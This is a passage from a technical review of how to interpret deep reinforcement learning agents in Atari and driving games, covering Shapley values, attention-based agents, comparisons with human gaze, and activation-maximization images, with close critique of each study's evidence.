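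They also measured how often a frame filtered through the map led to the same action as the original. VisionMask reached about 99% in the three Atari games, while blur reached between 27% and 46%. The test puts blur at a disadvantage because it multiplies each pixel by its saliency, so a map with many middling values fades the whole frame. Greydanus and colleagues never meant their blur scores to be used as a filter.

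RISE was the most robust method in all six environments, meaning that its maps changed least when the frame changed slightly. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that RISE benefits from using the same type of perturbation as the test. Its maps were also nearly uniform, and a completely uniform map would get a perfect robustness score without explaining anything about the agent.

In a survey, 63 people saw nine decisions with VisionMask's maps, and in over 89% of the responses, they said the maps helped them understand the agent. They judged only whether the maps seemed helpful, so the survey isn't evidence that the maps are faithful.

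### Shapley values

An insertion curve depends on a single order of uncovering pixels. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging over every possible order. If $v(C)$ is the output when the network knows only the features in the set $C$, then feature $i$ out of $n$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

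where $F$ is the set of all features. When either of two cues is enough to raise an output from 0 to 1, whichever comes first gets the full credit, so each averages 0.5 instead of the 0 that hiding one cue at a time would give. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a short list of fairness conditions, including that the scores add up to the total change in output and that interchangeable features get equal credit.

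These guarantees don't establish that $v$ is the right quantity to divide up. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that applying the method to a value function can be badly misleading. In one example, an agent on a small grid always moves north. Doing so is worth 8 from either of the two lower squares and 9 from either of the two upper ones, so the average prediction is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But hiding that coordinate from the agent wouldn't change its behavior or its return, because it would still move north and collect 8.

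The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function is 0 everywhere and every square gets a Shapley value of 0, including the two that determine where the agent must block.

Beechey and colleagues instead propose hiding some features from the agent in one state and measuring how much reward it loses by acting on the rest. In a taxi game, they found that if the passenger's location was hidden before pickup, the agent did worse when it was shown the destination, because it tended to drive there first.

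In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) expand this into three targets: the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. If a road sign makes a car turn right when turning left would be just as quick, the sign explains the behaviour but contributes nothing to the outcome. In these terms, an actor's saliency map concerns behaviour and a critic's map concerns predictions of outcomes, but neither concerns the outcomes themselves.

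Shapley values don't remove the fill-in problem. Suppose that in Pong the ball and the opponent's paddle are either both high or both low, equally often, and a policy moves up exactly when the ball is high. There are two standard ways to hide the ball in a frame where both are high:

- Average over real situations that match what remains visible. A high opponent implies a high ball, so the policy still moves up, and the ball and the opponent get 0.25 each. The opponent gets half the credit although the policy ignores it.
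- Fill in a ball position independently of the opponent. The ball now gets 0.5 and the opponent gets 0, which is correct, but only after asking the policy about a low ball with a high opponent, which never occurs in normal play.

Beechey and colleagues prefer the first option, because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They add that neural networks usually make some use of every input, so few features play no part at all. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to find out which information could account for the behaviour. But the first option hides whether a Pong agent uses the ball or the opponent, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know that.

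The other obstacle is that computing exact Shapley values for $n$ features requires evaluating $2^n$ sets of features and averaging each over all the states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to predict the output for any set of visible features and another to predict the Shapley values directly. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the errors fell below 0.01. The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training converged there too, but nobody could compute the exact values to check the predictions.

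An Atari frame has 7,056 pixel positions after preprocessing, far more than 36. Treating each object as one feature would make the number manageable, but someone would have to supply the list of objects, as with object saliency maps.

### A correct ranking of the wrong thing

Even a saliency map that ranks pixels perfectly doesn't show what the network computes from them. Suppose three Breakout agents all depend on the bricks around a gap at the left of the wall. One network detects gaps anywhere, one counts bright pixels in the two leftmost columns, and one responds to the corner of a brick at a particular spot. In a given frame, the same map could be correct for all three. Randomizing the weights would change the map for each agent, and all three insertion curves could rise quickly. Only moving the gap would distinguish the agents, and Atrey and colleagues ran this kind of test.

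When an explanation fails in such an experiment, faithfulness tests can still help to show why. If the map came from a method that responds to the learned weights, the person's reading of the map is more likely to be wrong than the map itself. The original blur maps are barely sensitive to the output layer in DQNs, so with those the map may also be at fault.

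## Does building attention into an agent show what it uses?

All the saliency maps described so far come from a calculation added after training, which can misrepresent the network. Some researchers instead build the map into the agent. An attention layer gives each part of the picture a weight, and the agent chooses its action from the weighted result, so the map is part of the agent's computation and doesn't have to be estimated. (Masking everything except named objects is different, because a person decides beforehand what the agent can use.) However, a high weight on a part of the picture may not mean that the agent uses the pixels there.

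### Keys, queries and answers

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott, Zoran and colleagues trained an agent of this kind on 57 Atari games. Convolutional layers and a recurrent layer first turn the colour frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, with 128 numbers per cell. Eight of these numbers are the cell's key, which determines how much weight the cell gets, and the other 120 are its value, the information it passes on.

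The network then adds the same 64 numbers, called the spatial basis, to the key and the value. They encode the cell's position through products of waves, such as $\cos(\pi u i/h)\cos(\pi v j/w)$ for row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with height $h$ and width $w$, where $u$ and $v$ are frequencies.

A second recurrent network chooses the actions. Its memory from the previous step produces four queries, each with 72 numbers to match the length of the extended keys. For each query $q$, the agent compares the query with every key $K$, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values $V$ according to those weights:

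$$\tilde A_{ij} = \sum_l q_l K_{ijl}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\tilde A_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{\tilde A_{i'j'}}}, \qquad a_c = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} V_{ijc}$$

The weights $A$ form the attention map, and the sum $a$ is the answer. The four answers contain 184 numbers each, or 736 in total, compared with 69,120 in the full grid. The recurrent network chooses the action from these answers, the queries, its own memory, and the previous action and reward.

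For example, a grid has two cells, with an enemy moving at speed 3 in the left cell and nothing in the right. Each key has one number for content (2 on the left, 0 on the right) and one for position (−1 on the left, 1 on the right). A query of (1, 0) matches content only, so the comparisons give 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the values contain speed and position, the answer is a speed of 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 and a position of −0.88 + 0.12 = −0.76. This indicates a fast enemy, probably on the left. Without the position numbers, the answer would be the same whichever cell contained the enemy.

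A query of (0, −1) matches position only, and gives comparisons of 1 and −1 and therefore the same weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The two queries produce identical maps in this frame, but if the enemy moved to the right, the larger weight would move with it under the first query and stay on the left under the second. Mott and colleagues call the first a "what" query and the second a "where" query. A real query can mix the two.

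### Did attention improve play?

A human-normalized score is 0% for random play and 100% for a human reference player. The attention agent's median score across the games was 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for a deeper network without attention or memory and 45.0% for that network with a recurrent layer added. The mean scores, in the same order, were 1,649%, 1,480% and 1,222%.

The advantage is less clear game by game. The attention agent beat the network without memory in 26 games, lost in 26 and tied in five. It did far better in Amidar (1,139% against 51%) and far worse in Chopper Command (12% against 5,885%). The recurrent baseline scored 0.3% in Alien and evidently failed to learn some games at all, so beating it means little. The scores do support the conclusion that an agent can play well through this narrow channel.

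Mott and colleagues also trained two variants on seven games to test whether the queries need to depend on the agent's memory. One used fixed queries, and the other had no queries and weighted each cell by the size of its key.

| Game | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
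| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |
| Median | 541.1% | 274.8% | 274.5% |

Mott and colleagues report a significant drop in six of the seven games, but the table shows five, since Enduro is a tie. Both of the lower medians are the Enduro scores. In Seaquest the fixed queries did about 50 times better, which they attribute to enemies that follow a set pattern. The original design scored 546.5% in Seaquest in the main comparison, though, so its score of 28.2% here may just be the result of a poor training run. The large drops in the other five games are still good evidence that memory-based queries help the agent play, but they don't show whether its attention maps are accurate.

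### Trip wires and paths

Videos of the maps suggested several strategies. In Space Invaders, a bright spot moved along on each side of the player's ship, and the ship dodged when a bullet crossed one of them. In Breakout, the weight was spread around the ball until the ball passed a certain point, then narrowed to a short line on its path. The paddle moved towards the ball when the ball crossed that line. Mott and colleagues call these spots and lines "trip wires".

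In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the attention weight was concentrated along the corridors leading away from the player. When a ghost was in the way, the weight appeared on a different path or the player took a different path. The paper describes this as scanning possible routes before choosing a safe one.

Mott and colleagues separated "what" from "where" by splitting each comparison $\tilde A_{ij}$ into a part from the cell's content and a part from its position, then colouring the map by the difference. In Enduro, one query detected cars on the horizon and then tracked them, and the content part became dominant after it detected a car. Another query depended mostly on position and covered the road just ahead of the player's car.

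The colouring is better supported than the strategies because it comes directly from the network's own numbers, while the strategies were inferred from watching videos. In Atrey and colleagues' survey, no experiment backed any of the claims based on attention maps. If a bright spot works as a trip wire, a bullet on it should trigger a dodge and a bullet just beside it should not, which could be tested by pasting bullets into the frame. Route scanning could be tested by placing a ghost in either a bright corridor or an equally near dark one and seeing which placement changes the agent's turn.

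### A fish, a cut-off and a blur

Mott and colleagues ran three checks on whether the agent uses what the attention map highlights. In the first, they pasted a fish into frames of Seaquest so that it came from the left at the start of the game, which never happened in training. The attention weight settled on the fish, and the agent moved towards it, fired and turned away. The shot couldn't destroy the fish because it was only in the image. The agent then turned back and fired again.

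This shows the agent was responding to the screen rather than replaying a memorized sequence. But an agent without attention might well have shot at the fish too, and they did not test one. To show that the reaction depended on the attention weights, they would have had to set the weight on the fish to zero and see whether the agent ignored it.

For the second check, Mott and colleagues removed the dim parts of each map by setting every weight below a tenth of the highest one to zero, then rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Over 15 games per condition, the agents scored 88% ± 11% of their original score in Breakout, 89% ± 13% in Ms. Pac-Man, 116% ± 29% in Seaquest and 98% ± 12% in Space Invaders.

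This result is the most direct evidence that the agent doesn't rely on dim cells. The removed cells could have mattered a great deal. For example, if one cell has a weight of 0.5 and the other 539 share the rest equally, the cut-off removes half of the total weight. However, the margins of error are wide, and the Breakout result is compatible with a loss of about a third. The cut-off also leaves a map with equal weights unchanged, because no cell falls below a tenth of the maximum. Mott and colleagues show that some maps were sharply peaked and others spread out, so the result is stronger evidence about the peaked ones.

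For the third check, they computed blur maps using the method of Greydanus and colleagues. In Ms. Pac-Man, the blur map for the policy matched one of the four attention maps, and the one for the value estimate matched another that reached further along the corridors. In an agent without attention, the value estimate depended mainly on the score display.

The agreement is useful because the blur changes the pixels, while the cut-off changes only the grid. But Mott and colleagues judged the agreement by eye on a few examples. They also left the agent's memory of earlier frames intact, as Greydanus and colleagues had.

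### What does a bright cell contain?

The main objection to the claim that the map shows what the agent uses is that the network mixes information between locations before it applies attention. In Pong, for instance, the convolutional layers could copy the ball's height into the cell that contains the agent's paddle. If all the weight then fell on that cell, the map would highlight the paddle and leave the ball dark, even though the action depended on the ball. The cut-off check would not detect this, because the agent would not need the dark cells.

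The layer sizes that Mott and colleagues report allow a lot of such mixing. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, but each covers a 20-by-20-pixel window. The recurrent layer below the attention combines each cell with its neighbours, which widens the window to 36 by 36 pixels, so any point on the screen falls within the windows of about 20 cells. The layer repeats this at every step, so information can move one cell further each time. Something at the top of the screen could therefore affect a cell at the bottom within about 25 steps, or under two seconds of play.

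The recurrent network that picks the action has a memory, so an object can still affect the action when the current attention map gives its location little weight. A location's contribution also depends on the value being weighted. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 adds less to the output than a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5.

These calculations show only what the network could do. The agreement with the blur maps suggests that information did not travel very far in the Ms. Pac-Man frames. Mott and colleagues say that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making", but they still present attention as a more reliable guide to causes than other saliency methods. Their evidence supports this claim for cells of the hidden grid, but much less for pixels.

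The problem is worse for the coarse 7-by-7 grid of a standard DQN. Each cell covers about 2% of the frame when drawn over it, but depends on a window of 36 by 36 pixels, about 18% of the frame. The cells are also drawn in the wrong place near the edges. For example, the last cell in a row appears at pixels 72 to 84, but its window runs from 48 to 84.

In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) recognize this problem in their own agent, which adds an attention module on the 7-by-7 grid to Rainbow, a descendant of DQN. They call the simple overlay "highly inaccurate". They find the cell with the highest attention score and compute the derivative of that score with respect to the pixels. Their preferred version shows every pixel with a non-zero derivative, however small its effect. This corrects the location, but the derivative shows which pixels made the cell's score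 high, not which pixels determined the action.

### Keeping the locations apart

One solution is to prevent the mixing. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) use first layers whose windows don't overlap, so each pixel belongs to exactly one cell. The network then computes a single attention map, multiplies each cell's features by that cell's attention weight, and only then applies ordinary overlapping layers. Pham and Cangelosi trained this agent on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames each.

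Its median score was 157% of the human level, compared with 140% for the same agent without the new layers. (The paper's table labels these figures as means and much larger ones as medians, but the labels are probably swapped, since a few huge scores usually raise Atari means far above the medians.) An agent with only the non-overlapping layers reached 134%. Keeping the locations separate therefore seems to do little harm to performance as long as ordinary layers follow.

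Pham and Cangelosi also show maps from Mott and colleagues' agent in which the highlight misses the object. In Space Invaders, one map's highlight lies above and to the left of the enemies, and another's below and to the left. One would expect this if several cells contain each enemy and the softmax can select any of them.

The researchers' own maps line up closely with the objects, but the researchers judged the maps only by eye and did not test whether the agent needs the highlighted areas. A low attention weight also doesn't remove a feature. If attention shrinks a feature to a hundredth of its size, later layers can multiply it by 100 and use it as before.

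Two of their findings are reasons for caution. They found clear maps in every game, whether or not the agent scored well. An agent trained on one of two games, Krull and Hero, also produced sensible-looking maps when they ran it on the other. They take this as a sign of reliability, but a map that looks right in a game the agent never learned may be highlighting objects in general. If so, its clarity is little evidence of what the agent used to make any decision.

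In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) went further and used no convolutional layers. They tested their AttentionAgent on a car racing game and a Doom level, not on Atari. The agent cuts the screen into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels, and each patch splits one vote among all the patches. The agent then selects the ten patches with the most votes and passes only their positions, 20 numbers in total, to a tiny recurrent network. This selection has no useful gradient, so they trained the agent's 3,667 parameters with an evolutionary algorithm.

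The agent scored 914 in the racing game, where 900 counts as solving it. Changing the colours of the road and grass lowered its score to 866, while a PPO agent fell from 865 to 505. With black bars at the sides of the screen, it scored 900 and the PPO agent scored 615. Both changes test what the agent ignores, and it handled them well. It did much worse with a fake second lane beside the road, because it crossed over and drove on that lane.

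Even with such a strict selection, the bright patches may not show what matters. Tang and colleagues replaced the grass with random noise and trained new agents from scratch. The ten chosen patches were always on the noise and never on the road, yet the agent scored 577 on average. With 20 patches it scored 660. They call this a "noise-avoiding policy". Presumably the agent used the positions of the noisy patches to work out where the road was not. Someone looking only at the map would conclude that the agent was ignoring the road.

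The unselected patches also influence the selection, since all 529 patches contribute to it. The map shows what the agent finally receives, but not why those ten patches were chosen.

### Attention as an optional extra

Attention maps are also weaker evidence when the design doesn't force the agent to depend on them. Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015) described an early Atari agent whose design did force this dependence in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*. They added attention and a recurrent memory to a DQN. The "soft" version takes a weighted sum over the 49 cells of the last convolutional layer, and the "hard" version samples one cell according to the weights.

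The soft version scored 7,263 in Seaquest, compared with 1,284 for a DQN, but only 11 in Breakout, compared with 241. The hard version scored 3,005 in Seaquest, where it never learned to surface for air, and 20 in Breakout. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that training had covered too few consecutive steps for the memory to learn Breakout, but using more steps did not close the gap. Their agent had no spatial basis, so the sum may also have discarded the positions of the ball and paddle.

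In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) aimed to add an attention layer without lowering the agent's performance. They placed it between the convolutional and fully connected layers of the standard 2015 network, where it multiplies each cell's features by a positive number. They trained five agents of each design with PPO on each of six games and played 8,192 games with each agent. The "sparse" design uses the standard convolutional layers, while the "dense" design uses layers with smaller windows to make the attention maps sharper and then sums over the cells. The last two columns show their versions of the two earlier designs, with the recurrent memory removed from the first.

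| Game | No attention | Sparse | Dense | Sorokin-style | Yang-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 | 701 | 583 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 | 601 | 605 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 | 2,182 | 3,851 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 | 3,111 | 3,943 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 | 1,453 | 1,670 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 | 2,096 | 2,562 |

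The sparse design matched or beat the network without attention in every game except Beam Rider, where the difference is small. Its large gain in Space Invaders is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 13,230. The dense design gave much sharper maps but usually scored lower. The Sorokin-style agent also loses the positions by summing over the cells, but it did well in Breakout, so that loss can't fully explain the original agent's failure there.

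The sparse layer may not hurt performance because the agent can work around it. If all the layer's weights are 0, it multiplies every feature by 0.69 and has no other effect. Even when the multipliers differ, the next layer can cancel them because it has separate weights for each position. A feature that the attention layer multiplies by 0.1 keeps its full effect if the next layer gives it a weight of 10. The map therefore shows how the layer rescales the features, but a dark area is little evidence that the agent ignores that area.

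### Do agents look where people look?

Some researchers have used human gaze as a reference because there is no correct answer to compare an agent's attention with. *Atari-HEAD* (2019) is a data set of eye movements and joystick moves from people playing 20 Atari games. The game paused between frames until the player acted, which gave players time to look at what mattered.

Nikulin and colleagues compared their attention maps with these eye movements in five games. One of their measures, normalized scanpath saliency, rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. A random map scores about 0. No design was best overall. In Space Invaders, the Sorokin-style agent scored 1.90 and the dense design −0.23. In Enduro, the sparse design led with 1.59. A few results in their table are below chance, although they write that all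 the models did better than random. On another measure, where chance is 0.5, the sparse design scored 0.45 in Seaquest, even though it played that game best among the designs in the table above.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with blur maps of ordinary PPO agents, which have no attention layer. They trained a network on the eye-tracking data to predict where a person would look in any frame. Across six games, the correlation between its predictions and the agents' maps rose from 0.17 before the agents were trained to 0.32 afterwards. About half of the final similarity was therefore present before training, probably because both people and untrained networks respond to conspicuous objects.

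During training, the similarity between the agents' maps and human gaze correlated strongly with game score (0.81 on average). Similarity to a map of moving objects correlated less strongly (0.40), so the result isn't only due to agents learning to respond to motion. This suggests that better agents tend to depend on more of the things people look at. But in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' maps were more human-like than usual just before the agent lost a life. Guo and colleagues interpret this as good perception followed by a bad decision.

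Agreement with human gaze doesn't show that a map is faithful to the network. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to cheat by using hint pixels. An accurate map of such an agent highlights the hint, where a human player would have no reason to look, so a map that wrongly highlighted the ball would agree better with human gaze.

Guo and colleagues' experiments with the discount factor provide a less artificial case. Breakout agents with a discount factor of 0.9 depended mainly on the ball, while those with 0.9999 depended on the number of lives left, which people rarely look at. The second group's map may look less human-like because it correctly shows what those agents use.

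Gaze is also an incomplete record of what people use. Guo and colleagues point out that players can remember an object or notice it without looking straight at it. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead derives its human maps from how people played. In one scene, the human map highlighted a nearby ghost that was only at the edge of where the player was looking, while the agent's map extended to more distant opponents and small items. In another, the human map emphasised the aliens directly above the player, while the agent's map covered most of the aliens.

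*CR-Eyes* (2026) describes an agent that models how players move their eyes over an Atari screen. Over whole games, its gaze stayed mostly at the upper left, where its character starts, while people looked mainly at the centre. The agent's games were shorter, but systematic differences remained when they were compared with only the early part of the human games. The agent had learned to fixate on its character, but it played badly.

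## Can one generate images that show what an agent responds to?

Saliency and attention maps show which parts of an existing frame matter. Activation maximization instead searches for an image that makes one part of the network, such as a hidden unit or a Q-value, respond as strongly as possible. Ideally, a unit that detects submarines would yield a picture of a submarine, even if nobody had guessed what the unit does.

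### Why optimized images turn into noise

The search usually starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the response. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) compares this to ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. If $f(x)$ is the response to an image $x$, the goal is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[ f(x) - \lambda R(x) \big]$$

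where $R$, the regularizer, is a penalty for unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Without a regularizer, the method rarely works. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide based on an image classifier, reports that the result is mostly noise and fine patterns that excite the network but don't occur in real images. For example, suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on each of the 4 pixels where a ball should be, and a random weight of +0.001 or −0.001 on each of a DQN's other 28,220 inputs. The small weights nearly cancel on a plain background, but the search can set every input with a positive weight to full brightness and the rest to black. The roughly 14,110 small positive weights then add about 14.1 to the response, compared with 4 from the ball, and the picture is almost entirely speckle.

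A penalty of 0.01 per unit of brightness would remove the speckle, because each speckled pixel adds only 0.001 to the response. It would also remove any real feature that was equally faint. Other regularizers penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift the image at random between steps so that only patterns that tolerate the shift remain. To keep the result close to natural images, a newer method called MACO fixes the strength of each spatial frequency and adjusts only how the waves line up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO for image classifiers.

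The strongest regularizers restrict the search to images that a generative model trained on real images can produce. The results look the most realistic, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generative model.

Searching real frames for those that activate a unit most strongly avoids the noise in optimized images, but it can't separate things that occur together. In Seaquest, for example, the submarine may blink while the oxygen bar is nearly empty. Frames from the game might not show which of the two a unit detects, but an optimized image could in principle contain only one of them.

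### Readable images from some Atari units

Such and colleagues connected their Atari agents to Lucid, a software library for making these images. They optimized the whole stack of four frames, usually with random shifts as the only regularizer. For some images they also penalized brightness and differences between neighbouring pixels.

One study compared a DQN with Rainbow, its more advanced descendant. In Seaquest, the image generated for Rainbow's first output unit seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed. Images that maximized or minimized the DQN's Q-values were not readable. In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, one of the first three units in Rainbow's fully connected layer seemed to capture the lanes.

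The two networks' output units measure different things, so this doesn't show that Rainbow learned clearer features than the DQN. Rainbow predicts a probability for each of many possible returns, and its first output is in effect the probability of a very low one. A DQN output is a single Q-value, which many unrelated situations can raise. The comparison is fairer in the third convolutional layer, where both networks gave images that resembled game objects. In Pong, these included vertical lines and small dots that looked like paddles and balls. Such and colleagues tuned the regularizers for the Seaquest images by hand to improve their quality, which may also have made them look more like the game.

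The clearest result, the submarine detector mentioned earlier, came from videos of an agent's activations, not from activation maximization. Such and colleagues displayed every unit's activation next to the game and noticed that the brightest unit in an Ape-X agent's third layer followed the submarine. They confirmed this with the recorded image patches that activated the unit most. They found no such specialized unit in the agents trained by evolutionary algorithms.

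Patches also helped them interpret the optimized images. The image for one Rainbow unit contained objects that blink between frames, and the patches showed that the unit responded most when the submarine was blinking and about to run out of air. Another unit's image was hard to interpret, but its patches showed the submarine close to the surface. The optimized images were therefore most useful as hints to check against real frames.

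### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

Activation maximization failed almost completely on a PPO agent trained for about 2 billion steps on CoinRun. Images for the first layer looked comparable to those from an image classifier, but a middle layer produced only shapeless clouds of colour. The researchers tried several remedies:

- They made the random shifts larger and smaller.
- They penalized strong first-layer activations, because the clouds contained many extreme colours such as pure red or cyan. This shrank the extreme regions but did not make the images clearer.
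- They changed the target, for example to combinations of units or to the pattern of activations that a real frame produces.
- They retrained the agent with randomly generated sprites or with noise added to the frames, and briefly tried training it on adversarial images.

None of this noticeably improved the images, even though patches from real game frames showed that the same middle layer contained features for coins and other recognizable objects.

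*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) reports a similar failure with an Atari DQN, despite smoothness penalties, blurring, random shifts, rotation and scaling. It concludes that the agent's features are "not complex enough" to reconstruct a frame. If a network needs only the heights of a ball and a paddle, its units contain no information about what the rest of the screen should look like.

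"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that images optimized to show what a CoinRun agent responds to may be hard to interpret because the agent relies on visual shortcuts. For example, an agent can recognize a coin by a small configuration of pixels that occurs nowhere else in the game. But an optimized image can contain any pattern, so a unit that detects coins in the game may also respond to many patterns that have nothing to do with coins.

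The two explanations are compatible. Simple features explain why the search doesn't produce a whole frame, but a simple ball detector should still produce a recognizable ball, so shortcuts are needed to explain why even the fragment is unrecognizable. The readable images from Rainbow also count against a general claim that game-playing agents' features are too simple.

Retraining with random sprites should have made shortcuts harder to use, so its failure is evidence against the second explanation, but only weak evidence because the researchers thought simple pixel patterns could still solve the altered game. A more direct test would be to optimize only a coin-sized patch inside a real frame. If a patch that looks nothing like a coin raised the agent's value estimate as much as a real coin does, the shortcut explanation would be much more convincing.

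### Searching among frames that look like the game

Rupprecht and colleagues responded to the failure by using a generative model as the regularizer. Their model, a variational autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses a frame $s$ into a code of 100 dimensions, and a decoder that draws a frame $\hat s$ from the code. They trained it on 10,000 frames of the agent's play by minimizing

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,(\hat s_i - s_i)^2 + \eta\,\|A(s) - A(\hat s)\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{KL}$$

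The first term measures the error at each pixel $i$. The second compares the agent's outputs $A$ for the real and reconstructed frames, so the agent should react to both in the same way. The KL term keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so one can draw new codes that decode into plausible frames.

The weights $w_i$ come from the agent's saliency map, made by guided backpropagation and scaled to add up to 1. Without them, small objects contribute little to the reconstruction error. Leaving out a ball of 4 white pixels adds 4 to the squared error, while an error of 0.03 in each of the frame's 7,056 pixels adds about 6.4. An ordinary autoencoder can therefore reduce its error more by correcting the small errors than by drawing the ball. If the ball has half of the total saliency, leaving it out adds 0.5 to the weighted error, and the small errors elsewhere add only about 0.00045.

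This use of guided backpropagation is less risky than using it to explain an agent, but it can still affect the results. If the saliency map misses a small object, the generative model is less likely to draw it, and the object may be missing from every generated frame.

After training, the decoder stays fixed and gradient descent searches for a code $u$ that minimizes

$$E(u) = T\big(q(u)\big) + \alpha\,\text{KL}(u)$$

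where $q(u)$ contains the agent's Q-values for the frame that $u$ decodes into. The KL term again discourages unusual codes. The target $T$ depends on the kind of state the researcher wants to see:

- For a state that favours a particular action, the search raises that action's Q-value.
- For a state with no good options, it lowers the highest Q-value.
- For a state in which every action is good, it raises the lowest Q-value.
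- For a critical state, it widens the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values.

To make the highest Q-value easier to optimize, Rupprecht and colleagues replace it with a soft maximum:

$$M(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

For Q-values of 1 and 3, this gives about 2.76 when $\beta = 1$ and almost exactly 3 when $\beta = 5$.

Most of the states generated for about 50 Atari games are recognizable as frames from the right game. We can infer little about the agents from this, because the decoder learned from real frames and also produced reasonable frames for Montezuma's Revenge, where the DQN had not learned a meaningful policy. The situations that appear for each target could be more informative.

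### Low oxygen and careful pedestrians

In Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues generated states that maximized the Q-value of each action in turn. Many of these states showed a low oxygen bar, regardless of the action. Going up is the only sensible move when air is short, so they concluded that the agent hadn't learned that it needed to surface. They confirmed this by watching it play and seeing that it died mainly from suffocation, not collisions.

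The games are good evidence that the agent failed to surface. The images are weaker evidence, because an agent that regularly suffocates is often low on oxygen, so the generative model would generate many low-oxygen frames even without a target. The share of low-oxygen frames among random samples would be a useful comparison.

The interpretation also depended on what the researchers expected. For a second Seaquest agent, trained with the actor-critic method ACKTR, they searched for critical states and again got frames with low oxygen. This time they took the low oxygen as a sign that the agent could either survive or suffocate. The searches had different targets, so both interpretations may be correct, but a low oxygen bar alone doesn't show whether an agent understands oxygen.

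In a driving simulator, Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent among "reasonable" pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated 16 states with a low expected return. These contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent didn't recognize pedestrians as a danger. When they tested it among pedestrians who crossed while looking at their phones, it ran people over.

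The prediction was correct, but the generative model, rather than the agent, might explain the missing collisions. The model was trained on scenes in which people almost never stepped in front of the car, so it may have been unable to generate this situation. An agent that assigned a low value to having a pedestrian in front of the car could then have produced the same 16 images. Placing a pedestrian there and recording the agent's value estimate would have tested the suspicion directly.

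A related objection is that the generative model might only reproduce its training frames. Rupprecht and colleagues compared each generated driving state with its closest training frame, and 73% of the generated states differed noticeably in more than a fifth of their pixels. This rules out simple copying but not poor image quality, since a badly drawn frame would also differ in many pixels.

### Playing from reconstructed frames

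To test whether the generative model keeps what the agent needs, the researchers ran each frame through the encoder and decoder during play and let the agent see only the reconstruction. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| Game | Real frames | Full method | Saliency weights only | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | 14 | 4 | −8 |
| Atlantis | 108 | 109 | 98 | 95 |
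| Q*bert | 64 | 31 | 28 | 26 |

The full method recovers the whole score in Pong, but in Q*bert the agent loses more than half of its score, and the full method is only slightly better than an ordinary autoencoder. The reconstructed Q*bert frames must leave out something the agent uses or add something that misleads it.

This makes generated Q\*bert states unreliable in two ways. Enemies may be missing from low-value states because the decoder draws them badly, not because the agent ignores them. A generated frame may also get a high Q-value because of a drawing error that would never appear in the real game. With only three games tested, nobody knows how many other games resemble Pong and how many resemble Q\*bert.

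Even the Pong result doesn't guarantee that the agent responds to what a person sees in a generated frame. The decoder is trained to reproduce the agent's outputs, and it could do this partly through faint patterns that a person would overlook. The test also uses reconstructions of ordinary play, while the search looks for extreme Q-values, where the generated frames may be less accurate.

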